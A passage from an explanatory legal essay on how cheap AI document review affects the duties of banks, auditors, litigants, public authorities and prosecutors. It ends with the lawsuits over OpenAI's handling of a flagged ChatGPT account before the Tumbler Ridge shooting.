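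Unlike the Hand formula, this comparison does not depend on how much harm a check would prevent. A drug company that uses AI to decide which doctors its sales staff should visit will find it awkward to explain why two employees check a sample of its payments to those doctors by hand, because it has shown that it can afford the technology and knows how to use it. The guidance is not law, however, and prosecutors may also give credit to a programme that concentrates on high-risk transactions even if it failed to prevent the misconduct.

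In Britain, a similar judgement can decide whether an organisation is guilty of a crime. Since September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 if an employee or agent commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, even if its managers did not know. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

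Suppose a salesman at an energy supplier lied to customers on recorded calls, and the supplier's staff listened to one call in a hundred. If software could have transcribed and checked every call cheaply, the supplier would find it harder to prove that its procedures were reasonable. It would still have an argument if the software flagged thousands of honest calls, or if the supplier had good grounds to think the risk lay elsewhere. Under the government's guidance, procedures should be in proportion to the risk, but it will rarely be reasonable not to have assessed the risk at all.

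### TD Bank

Banks already use software to look for money laundering. A typical system creates an alert when a payment or a pattern of payments matches one of its rules, which banks call scenarios. An analyst then decides whether the bank should report the activity to the authorities. Screening a payment with software costs very little, so the main expense is usually the analysts' time.

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, left most of its payments out of this system. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, records that between January 2018 and April 2024 its automated system did not monitor 92% of transactions by number, or 74% by value. That came to more than 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3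 trillion. The bank excluded all domestic payments through the ACH network, which carries wages and bill payments, along with most cheques and transfers between its own accounts.

Three criminal networks moved about $671 million through the bank. A man whom staff knew as David sometimes deposited more than a million dollars in cash in a day, using accounts in other people's names. He also gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. On one day in July 2020, he made a $372,000 cash transaction at one New York branch and a $290,000 transaction at another.

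The bank's reasons were largely about cost. It expected departments to keep their budgets flat each year, and it spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. Between 2014 and late 2022 it added no new monitoring scenarios and removed at least nine. It made few other changes, and almost all of them were meant to reduce the number of alerts and so the cost of reviewing them. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, found in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) that the bank knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers and refused improvements it considered too expensive. The bank neither admitted nor denied the parts of the order that go beyond its guilty pleas.

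The penalties were among the largest of their kind. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* lists $1.8 billion in criminal penalties. FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion, and the OCC (2024), the federal regulator of national banks, imposed $450 million.

The case doesn't establish that a bank must monitor every payment. The unmonitored payments included both lower-risk and higher-risk ones, and the Justice Department did not suggest that every exclusion was unlawful. The department stressed that the bank had not systematically reviewed the exclusions since 2008, although employees had repeatedly warned of the gap. In 2012 the bank raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments, largely because it wasn't monitoring them, and an executive then rejected a proposal to start. The bank also admitted that it had wilfully failed to fix deficiencies it knew about, so its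 guilt did not depend on a close judgement about cost.

Screening more payments would not have been enough either. TD Bank's customers could send money through Zelle, a payment app, and in 2020 the bank added Zelle payments to two existing monitoring scenarios. These flagged customers who deposited more than $10,000 or transferred more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped a customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days, so the scenarios had almost no chance of catching suspicious Zelle payments. The bank could still truthfully say that it monitored Zelle, and its executives told the OCC so in 2021.

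Alerts also helped only if someone dealt with them. An earlier version of the bank's system had produced many alerts about a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme, but the bank failed to report roughly $900 million of suspicious activity in time. In 2019 a consultant found that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff could not concentrate on high-risk customers.

A rough calculation shows how much the system's settings affect the number of analysts needed. The bank left about 2.3 billion transactions a year unmonitored. If a new system had flagged one in every 1,000, and each alert had taken an analyst 20 minutes, the bank would have needed about 430 more full-time analysts. At one alert per 10,000 transactions, it would have needed about 43. A bank of this size could hardly call 43 analysts an unreasonable burden, but it would have a much better case against a system that required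 thousands.

### Westpac and duties that never depended on cost

Some reporting duties allow neither sampling nor the burden defence. American banks must report every cash transaction of more than $10,000, however much that costs, and identify the person who made it. TD Bank left David's name out of more than 500 such reports.

Australian banks must report every international transfer instruction. Westpac, one of the country's largest banks, failed to report more than 19.5 million of them on time, and in 2020 the Federal Court of Australia ordered it to pay A$1.3 billion, then the largest civil penalty in Australian history. Most of those failures came from faulty computer systems. AI could have helped Westpac notice the missing reports sooner, but the bank's duty to file them would have been the same however much checking cost.

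Westpac's other failures are more relevant to cheap review. AUSTRAC, the Australian regulator, had told banks which patterns of small payments to the Philippines and elsewhere in South-East Asia might indicate the purchase of child abuse material. Westpac did not introduce suitable automated checks for those patterns across its payment channels, or carry out proper checks on customers whose payments matched them. Each payment in such a pattern seems harmless, so detecting the pattern requires looking at many payments together. A random sample of individual payments would be nearly useless, which makes the case for having software read all of them unusually strong.

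### What the rules on monitoring expect now

American law requires each bank to have a programme based on its own risks, including continuing checks on its customers, but it does not require every bank to automate its monitoring. In the TD Bank plea, however, prosecutors and the bank agreed that an effective automated system is "necessary" for a bank of its "size and sophistication". That agreement does not bind other banks, though few large banks would want to argue against it in court.

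British rules are similar. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require firms to scrutinise customers' transactions throughout the relationship, to an extent that reflects the risk. A small firm may do this by hand, but a large bank hardly can. In 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined HSBC £63.9 million for weaknesses in automated systems that monitored hundreds of millions of transactions a month. HSBC had not adequately tested and updated the systems' settings, or checked that the data going into them were complete.

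American regulators want banks to use better tools but do not want to punish them for every gap. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule requiring banks' anti-money-laundering programmes to be risk-based and "reasonably designed". Once a bank had properly set up such a programme, its regulators could take certain kinds of action only over the most serious failures in running it. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal would direct more attention and resources towards higher-risk customers. According to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*, independent auditors could not substitute their own judgement for the bank's design decisions. An auditor could therefore not fail a bank merely for monitoring less than the auditor would have.

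Under the proposal, using AI would mainly count in a bank's favour. FinCEN would encourage banks to consider machine learning and generative AI (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) quotes a passage describing "artificial intelligence, federated learning, or other advanced monitoring tools" as ways for a bank to show that its programme works. FinCEN's director would consider whether a bank used such tools when deciding whether to take or support serious action against it, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*.

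A factor like this could still become something close to a duty. If most large banks adopted AI and received credit for it, a bank without it would look worse whenever something went wrong. But K2 Integrity, a consultancy, notes that many of the expectations about innovation appear in the preamble rather than in the rule, so their weight is uncertain. Comments on the proposal closed in June 2026, and it would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued a final rule.

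### Auditors and the thousands of exceptions

Auditing standards have for years let the extent of checking depend partly on its cost. An auditor gives reasonable assurance, rather than a guarantee, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one large or important enough to influence the people who rely on them. International Standard on Auditing 500 lets the auditor examine every item, pick out particular items, or draw a sample. The standard notes that examining everything may be appropriate when an information system repeats a calculation automatically, which makes a complete check cost-effective.

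Auditing standards also limit the burden defence. Under International Standard on Auditing 200, an auditor may not omit a procedure that has no alternative solely because of difficulty, time or cost. The same standard accepts that an audit must be completed within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, and that auditors cannot pursue every matter exhaustively. An auditor who samples would rely on that allowance, and a claimant would reply that AI review has made exhaustive checking practical. Both arguments would apply to the auditor in the UKJT statement, who faces a very large number of similar transactions.

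In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) amended its standards in 2024 to cover what it calls technology-assisted analysis. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. They set out what auditors must do if they use such analysis, including checking that electronic information from the company is reliable, but they do not require auditors to use it.

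The most demanding part concerns exceptions, the items that a test flags for investigation. The auditor has to consider whether they are misstatements, reveal a weakness in the company's controls, or contradict the original assessment of risk. Asking managers for an explanation may help, but the auditor still needs evidence that the explanation is right.

Suppose an auditor tests all two million of a company's sales, and 1% of the invoices don't match the delivery records. Investigating 20,000 exceptions at 15 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, far more than many audits have available, but the auditor can't ignore exceptions just because there are so many. If 18,000 of them differ by less than a dollar because of rounding, the auditor may be able to confirm that explanation for the whole group and then concentrate on the other 2,000. The duty to address every exception still gives cautious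 firms a reason to keep sampling, since an auditor who draws 100 invoices would expect to find only one mismatch.

Testing every recorded transaction can also miss errors and fraud. Software that checks every recorded sale cannot find a debt that the company never recorded, and it may accept a forged invoice that matches a forged delivery note. Auditors deal with these risks partly by getting evidence from outside the company, such as confirmations from its banks and customers. An audit firm that spent its whole budget on checking the ledger could produce a worse audit.

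### How much must an underwriter read?

When a company sells shares or bonds to the American public, the banks that underwrite the sale can be liable if the registration statement, which describes the company to investors, is materially false. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they have a defence if they prove that they made a "reasonable investigation" and reasonably believed the statement was true. The standard of reasonableness is the care that a prudent person would take in managing their own property. The issuing company does not have this defence.

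In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), a federal court in New York held that underwriters must make a reasonable attempt to verify what a company tells them. BarChris built bowling alleys and went bankrupt soon after selling bonds. Its registration statement had exaggerated its orders and concealed problems with its customers. The underwriters' lawyer had asked managers sensible questions, but had not read the company's important contracts or insisted on seeing some missing minutes of its meetings. The court declined to set a rule for how much underwriters must check, because that was a matter of judgement in each case.

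One lawyer could have read all the material in *BarChris*. Underwriters of a large company may face tens of thousands of contracts, and their lawyers commonly read only those above a certain value. If AI can cheaply search the rest for a few serious problems, such as a customer's right to cancel, reading only the larger contracts becomes harder to defend, especially when the underwriters already had the files and a search would have revealed the problem.

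Underwriters may rely more heavily on accounts that an independent auditor has certified, but not if there are warning signs. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, hid billions of dollars of costs before it collapsed in 2002. Two years later a federal judge refused to dismiss investors' claims against its underwriters, partly because a jury could find that WorldCom's costs had looked suspiciously low compared with its competitors'. The underwriters could have made that comparison without AI, but AI review could turn up many more such signs, and underwriters who saw them would have to investigate before relying on the auditor.

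### Is sampling finished?

Kotur (2026), in *Why spot-checking case files can no longer be a compliance strategy*, reports that British financial firms typically review around 10% of their files because that was what they could manage, not because anyone had calculated that it was safe. He predicts that once some firms show that they can check every file, regulators will "inevitably" expect the rest to do the same.

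Kotur's company sells the software, so his forecast is partly a sales pitch, and his figures vary. In a 2025 article he wrote that checking a mortgage file by hand took two or three hours, but in a 2026 article he put a manual review at between under an hour and almost two. The articles may describe different kinds of file, but AI would save much less time on the second estimate. Kotur also accepts that tougher regulators are not driving the change.

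The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor whether their customers get good outcomes. Firms can do much of this monitoring by sampling, since reading 400 random files would almost certainly reveal that a lender was giving unsuitable advice to 5% of its customers. The lender would have to read more files to find most of those customers, and it might have a duty to do so once it knew about the problem, or if unsuitable advice in a single case could lead to someone losing their home.

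Whether a regulator should accept sampling therefore depends on both the purpose and the cost of the check. None of the cost-based rules on data security, cybersecurity, copyright or workplace safety requires institutions to do everything they could, and FinCEN's proposal would give banks more freedom to decide where to look. But an institution whose regulator accepts sampling still needs a current reason for not checking the rest. HSE expects employers to review new controls from time to time, and TD Bank went more than a decade without systematically reconsidering what it had chosen not to monitor. A bank has a far better defence if it tests AI review on the payments it excludes from monitoring, finds that the alerts would overwhelm its analysts and records the result than if it still relies on what monitoring cost in 2008.

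## Can a litigant or public body still say that a search is too burdensome?

A litigant or public body can still refuse a search as too burdensome, but the number of documents alone is becoming a weak reason. A better reason is the work people must do after the search. The rules on searching records for lawsuits and public records requests refer to burden, and courts have been applying them to review software since 2012.

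### Proportionality in American lawsuits

Before a trial, the parties exchange documents in a process called discovery in the United States and Australia and disclosure in England. In American federal courts, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 limits discovery to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and how much the material would help resolve the case. They also consider whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit. A party need not search electronic sources that are "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost", such as old backup tapes. If challenged, the party must prove that burden or cost, and a judge can still order the search for good cause.

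This is similar to the Hand formula, with the value of the evidence in place of the harm prevented. But the side that requests the search usually benefits from it without paying for it, so it has little reason to ask for less.

A court can also refuse a request for irrelevant records, even if searching them would cost little. In a copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times resisted handing over records from its own internal AI tools, arguing that reviewing about 80,000 entries would take more than 1,300 hours, or about a minute each. The National Law Review reports that in September 2025 the judge refused the request as both irrelevant and disproportionate. Software might have saved most of those hours, but the judge could still have refused the request as irrelevant.

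### From permission to explanation

The older kind of review software learns from lawyers' decisions about some documents and predicts which others are relevant. Lawyers call this technology-assisted review, or TAR. Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, was the first judge to approve it, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). Three years later he wrote that American courts would allow TAR whenever a party wanted to use it.

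The English High Court approved technology-assisted review (TAR) in *Pyrrho* (2016), where both sides had agreed to it. Mills notes in *The Use of AI in Disclosure* that the court ordered it later that year in *Brown v BCA Trading*, although the parties disagreed. In *Brown*, however, the party that wanted TAR held most of the documents.

Peck faced the opposite situation in *Hyles v. City of New York*. Pauline Hyles, who worked in the city's finance department, alleged that the city had demoted her and replaced her with a white man. Her lawyers asked the court to make the city use TAR instead of keyword searches. Peck agreed that TAR was generally cheaper and better, and would have liked the city to use it. But he refused to order it, because the party that holds the documents is best placed to choose how to search them, and a search only has to be reasonable and proportional, not the best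 available. He added that declining TAR might be unreasonable if it became widely enough used, but "We are not there yet" (Peck, 2016).

In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand was less patient than Peck. He faulted the tug owners although only some of their competitors had radios. The two judges may have differed partly because the barges had already sunk when Hand ruled, while Peck could still tell the city to search again if Hyles later found gaps in its documents.

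Australian courts went further. In *McConnell Dowell v Santam* (2016), the Supreme Court of Victoria became the first court in the country to order technology-assisted review (TAR). Under the court's *Technology in Civil Litigation* (2018), TAR is ordinarily an acceptable way to search in larger cases, and a judge may order it with or without the parties' consent. The court also expects parties to use technology to save time and costs wherever possible. The Federal Court of Australia's *Technology and the Court Practice Note (GPN-TECH)* (2016) is weaker. Parties must consider and discuss technology early in a case, but advanced analytics is only one of the options listed, and the court warns that badly managed technology can itself be expensive.

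In England's business courts, parties to larger cases fill in the Ministry of Justice's *Disclosure Review Document*. Those who have decided against using technology-assisted review (TAR) are now expected to explain why, particularly if they have more than 50,000 documents. According to the National Law Review, a party that does use TAR doesn't have to justify that choice, provided that it considers the technology reasonable, proportionate and reliable.

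The available tool took about ten years to become an expected one, mainly through court rules rather than judgments against people who had searched the old way. The expectation is also limited, since a company with 60,000 documents may still have people read them all if it has a good reason. Similarly, the solicitor in the UKJT statement only has to raise the possibility of AI with a client. But a duty to explain still has some force. If hospitals had to record why they weren't using software to read their unreported X-rays, an injured patient's lawyer could test those reasons against the software's price at the time.

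A party that uses software also has to be open about it. In *Triumph Controls v Primus* (2018), the claimants had told the court that people would review all the documents. They instead used software on 220,000 of them and concluded that only 0.38%, about 840, would be relevant. Mondaq's *Judge criticises unilateral decisions taken by a party during the disclosure process* reports that Mr Justice Coulson found the exercise neither transparent nor independently verifiable and ordered a fresh manual review. The claimants had used software to save labour but had to pay for a manual review as well.

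### Two rulings on generative AI

Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal has accepted that cheaper review weakens the objection that a search is too burdensome. In *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025), Gormsen is suing on behalf of about 46.6 million British Facebook users, who she says had to accept an unfair bargain over their data. Meta opposed one of her requests, pointing out that it had already identified 2.4 million documents before any review. The tribunal was "not so troubled by the number of documents", because technology can now review them for much less than in the past. It also said that recent advances in technology-assisted review reduce the cost of a search and so change which searches are proportionate.

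But the tribunal did not think cheap review fully answered an objection about burden, because software cannot review every kind of document and an AI-led review still takes a lot of money and people. Meta's expert listed spreadsheets, photographs and handwritten notes among the documents that people would have to review.

The two sides also disagreed about which software to use. Gormsen's expert recommended aiR, the generative AI tool in Redgrave's test. Meta's expert preferred an older tool that keeps learning as reviewers work, and said aiR could process only about 250,000 documents per run, so 2.4 million would take about ten runs. Meta's solicitor called generative AI experimental for this purpose. The tribunal disagreed, at least where AI assists human reviewers, but it found Meta's plan workable and left the choice of tool to the solicitor in charge of the search.

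In June 2026 a federal court in California rejected the argument that a search should be widened because AI could do the reading. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, customers accuse the company of monopolising professional networking. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to reduce the files of 19 people to 204,444 documents. aiR, a generative AI tool, then decided which of those were relevant, and people checked only samples of its decisions. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) calls the ruling the first federal decision to accept this use of generative AI.

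The customers did not object to AI making the decisions, but they wanted it to read all the files, including those that the search strings had excluded. Judge Laurel Beeler held that this would be disproportionate. Two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes. LinkedIn would have to process and store several terabytes for the full set, and people would have to review the results. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* stresses that Beeler ruled on one set of facts and did not hold that falling AI costs can never justify a larger search.

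Making those 800 gigabytes searchable would cost $20,000 to $60,000 at the $25 to $75 per gigabyte that ComplexDiscovery found in its price survey. LinkedIn could easily pay that, and several times that amount for the other 17 people. The customers' main weakness was that they had not shown that the search strings missed anything. The British tribunal, by contrast, had already decided that the documents Gormsen wanted were important to her case. Cheap review seems to help a party that can first show why the unread documents matter.

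That is hard for the customers to show. Beeler also refused to make LinkedIn disclose its estimates of how many relevant documents the AI had missed, because the customers had not identified a specific deficiency in what they received. But as ComplexDiscovery points out, only the party that holds the rejected documents can measure how often the AI missed relevant ones. The customers therefore needed evidence of a deficiency before they could see the figures most likely to reveal one.

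Parties can avoid this problem by agreeing at the start what they will disclose about the review. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) describes an agreement in another case, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, that has separate terms for generative AI. Companies under criminal investigation may have less choice. *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* (Robey-Phillips and Solinger, 2026) reports that American prosecutors often demand details of how a company's review software works.

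Confidentiality can still be a good reason not to use AI. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) requires lawyers who put an opponent's documents into an AI tool to keep them confidential and to use the results only for the case. The court accepts that it may be "quite difficult" to be certain of this, and that this may influence whether a party uses AI at all.

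### Eighteen hours or twenty-four

Section 12 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets a public authority refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than a fixed limit, which is £600 for central government and £450 for most other bodies. Regulations value staff time at £25 an hour, so the limits amount to 24 and 18 hours of work. Authorities may count only the cost of establishing whether they hold the information, locating it, retrieving it and extracting it. In *Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police v Information Commissioner* (2011), the High Court held that time spent redacting what the authority may withhold does not count.

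Suppose someone asks a government department for its emails about a cancelled contract, and the department would have to search 3,000 messages to find them. Reading the messages at a minute each would take 50 hours and cost £1,250, so the department may refuse the request under section 12. If the department runs its own AI model at negligible cost, an official might need two hours to write the instructions and eight to check the results. Those ten hours would cost £250, and the department could no longer rely on section 12.

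The official then has 600 relevant emails to redact. At five minutes each, this takes another 50 hours, none of which counts towards the limit. A request that the department could once have refused on the basis of an estimate now takes 60 hours to answer. The limit on searching had also protected the department from having to redact the emails. AI shortens the search enough to remove that protection, but the official still has to do the redaction.

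AI could suggest the redactions too, but a person would have to check them, because a mistake can be serious. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a request with a spreadsheet that had a hidden sheet of data on about 9,500 officers and staff. The Information Commissioner, who enforces both freedom of information and data protection law, fined the force £750,000.

An authority that buys AI review as a service may see little change. At Epiq's listed price of £0.37 per document, £600 pays for about 1,620 documents, only slightly more than the 1,440 an official can read in 24 hours at one a minute. If the fee counts as a cost of locating information, the department in the example could still refuse, because the AI review alone would cost £1,110.

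Whether an authority has to consider AI depends on how obvious an option it is. In *Roberts v Information Commissioner* (2008), a tribunal held that the existence of a quicker method does not make an authority's estimate unreasonable unless the method is so obvious that it was unreasonable to ignore it. The test resembles Peck's remark in *Hyles*, and its result will likewise change as AI search becomes more common. An official whose email program already includes an AI search will find it hard to defend an estimate based on opening every message.

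Authorities can also refuse a request under section 14, which covers vexatious requests, if preparing the material for release would be grossly oppressive. Redaction time counts towards that burden, but the threshold is high, and 50 hours may not meet it for a large department. Counting redaction time under section 12 would be simpler, but it would also let authorities refuse requests for sensitive files that they now have to answer. A higher limit for search and redaction combined would be fairer to requesters.

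### Evidence on phones and cameras

In criminal cases, an innocent person can go to prison because nobody read a message. Prosecutors in England and Wales have to disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the defence. Investigators have to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. In December 2017 the prosecution of Liam Allan, a student charged with rape, collapsed after his barrister read messages from the complainant's phone. The police had about 40,000 of these messages and had not disclosed the ones that helped him.

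Prosecutors can also argue that a search is too burdensome. In *R v R* (2015), a fraud case with about seven terabytes of seized data, the Court of Appeal said that "the prosecution is not required to do the impossible". Prosecutors did not have to read and list every item, and could use search terms and samples if they explained their approach. AI weakens the ruling's premise that reviewing everything is impossible. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025), Jonathan Fisher's official review, puts a typical Serious Fraud Office case at five million documents, which would take one person about 50 working years to read at a document a minute. The review recommended more use of AI on such material, under a protocol shared by the investigating agencies.

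AI may be most useful for repeating a search. Investigators often do not know what will help the defence until the defendant has set out a case. If a man accused of assault later says that a friend saw the other person start the fight, software can search all the messages and body-camera footage again for signs of the friend. Repeating the search by hand would have taken almost as much work as the first one.

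Footage is harder to search than messages. A model that reads only a transcript would miss a suspect silently raising his hands, and even the best models make most of their mistakes on images. Prosecutors could tell the defence which software they used and what they asked it to find, so the defence could propose other searches.

The American rule has no exception for cost. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to guilt or punishment, and *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) extends this to favourable evidence known only to the police. But if nobody has watched the footage, the duty may go unnoticed. Cheap review could therefore make a large practical difference without any change in the law.

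In *Bater-James* (2020), the Court of Appeal in England said that investigators need reasonable grounds to think a witness's phone holds something relevant before they look through it. That requirement doesn't depend on cost, so it would still apply if software could read the whole phone for a few pounds.

### Larger requests

The British tribunal called technology "both a curse and a cure" for disclosure, because it has greatly increased the number of documents but also made them cheaper to search. Gormsen's lawyers, who wanted more disclosure, argued that Meta's objections about burden should carry less weight because AI could cut the time and cost of review.

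This partly worked. Meta had already reviewed its documents for an American lawsuit, *Klein*, and offered Gormsen the 480,000 that the review had found. The tribunal ordered a new search of the whole *Klein* collection, because the earlier reviewers had worked before the issues in her case were clear. But it rejected a "no stone unturned" approach and narrowed other requests. For example, Gormsen wanted Meta's terms with the 50 companies that supplied it with the most data, and the tribunal allowed at most 30.

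Larger requests can cancel out the savings from AI review. If AI review and its follow-up cost 60% as much as human review, a request that covers two-thirds more documents costs as much as the smaller request did with human review. Lawyers also have to check the relevant documents for privileged and confidential material, and larger requests give them more to check.

The number of freedom of information requests could grow faster, because they are free to make and AI can draft one in seconds. An authority may add together the cost of similar requests made within 60 working days by the same person or by people acting together. It cannot combine requests from 20 strangers who each used a chatbot to write to it. If each request takes ten hours, all 20 fall below the cost limit, though together they take 200 hours.

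When a request is too large, American judges can make the requesting party pay part of the cost, which freedom of information officers mostly cannot do. LinkedIn's customers would have had a stronger argument if they had offered to pay for AI to read the remaining files and for people to check what it found.

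## What follows once a review has flagged something?

Once a review has flagged something, the institution can no longer say it had no warning. In most of the cases discussed so far, nobody had read the record that mattered. In some newer lawsuits, software found a sign of danger, and the dispute is about what people did next. The law usually expects more of someone who knows of a danger than of someone who doesn't, so an institution that fears being sued may prefer not to review its records.

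### What a flag changes

An institution is liable in negligence only for harm that a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen. A flag makes harm easier to foresee and raises P in the Hand formula. In the earlier example, 60 of the 95,000 unread files contained a $20,000 error, so the expected loss from leaving any one of them unread was about $13. Of the 4,795 files the AI flagged, 48 contained an error, so the expected loss from ignoring a flagged file is about $200. Having a person read a file costs $40, so the institution could reasonably leave the file unread before it was flagged, but not afterwards.

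A flag can count against an institution even if no person sees it. In negligence, courts consider what a defendant ought to have known as well as what it did know, and an institution that pays for alerts ought to have someone read them. Some crimes and penalties require actual knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that treated a bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. A prosecutor might argue that this sum should also include an unread alert, although software is not an employee.

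The American retailer Target faced a lawsuit of this kind after hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from it in 2013. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Target's security software had raised alerts about the intrusion and that staff had not acted on them. Banks that had to replace the cards sued for negligence. In 2014 a federal judge let their claim go ahead, partly because they had plausibly alleged that Target failed to heed warning signs. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether ignoring the alerts was negligent.

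Knowledge alone does not always create a duty. A passer-by who sees a stranger in danger generally has no duty to help. American courts apply the same rule when the danger comes from a third person, unless the defendant has a special relationship with that person or the victim. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court held that the *Rowland* factors, which include the burden on the defendant, can limit a duty to protect people from others but cannot create one. So in California, cheap review does not by itself oblige a company to protect strangers from its customers.

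### The therapist's duty to protect

The best-known special relationship of this kind is between a therapist and a patient. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents' complaint, the psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

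In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. Justice Clark, dissenting, thought that patients who could not rely on confidentiality would avoid treatment, and that violence would increase as a result. Therapists also predict violence poorly, so a duty to act on their predictions would expose many harmless patients.

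The same court limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the threat was not aimed at an identifiable victim. A 1985 California statute then restricted therapists' liability to cases where the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

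### Directors who ignore warning signs

Company directors can also be liable for ignoring warnings, though shareholders find this very hard to prove. Caremark, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million to settle accusations that it had paid doctors for referring patients, and shareholders sued its directors on the company's behalf. In *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court said that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about problems reaches them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court explained that directors are liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

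*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a system run only by managers may not be enough. Three people died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with listeria, which tests had repeatedly found in the company's plants. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the tests. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled.

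AI review makes it cheaper to set up a reporting system but leaves a record of every warning directors received. Directors can also fail to monitor the AI review itself. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors ought to know about harm from AI agents that staff use without approval, even if they don't know the agents are being used. However, a shareholder suing under *Caremark* must show bad faith, so a board that read a summary of the flags and honestly misjudged it would not be liable. Any damages would go to the company, so these claims do little for the people the company harmed.

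### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI has acknowledged flagging her ChatGPT account for discussion of violence eight months before the attack. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the company considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided that the activity did not meet its threshold, and banned the account instead. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the attack.

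The claimants give a different account of that decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports their allegations that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any role. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but his apology does not establish that the company had a legal duty to do so.

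Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026, and 30 more people who were present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued in a San Francisco federal court in September. British Columbia's government filed its own suit there later that month, claiming that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, notes that none of the allegations had been tested in court. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the earlier suits so that the claimants can bring them in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are.

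OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company told the court it was not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

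In the most recent ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all the attacker's conversations and allowed only narrow redactions, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty or broke one.

*Thompson* helps OpenAI if the conversations did not point to a particular victim. The claimants could respond with at least two arguments. The first is that ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely, so OpenAI was more than a bystander. Corley described those answers as a central issue in the cases. The second is that OpenAI took on a duty by screening conversations, employing investigators and telling the public that it alerts the police to imminent and credible threats. Courts sometimes hold people liable for carelessly performing a voluntary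 protective service, usually if the carelessness increased the risk or someone relied on the service. But if a review system alone created the duty, a competitor that never screened conversations would be in a safer legal position than OpenAI.

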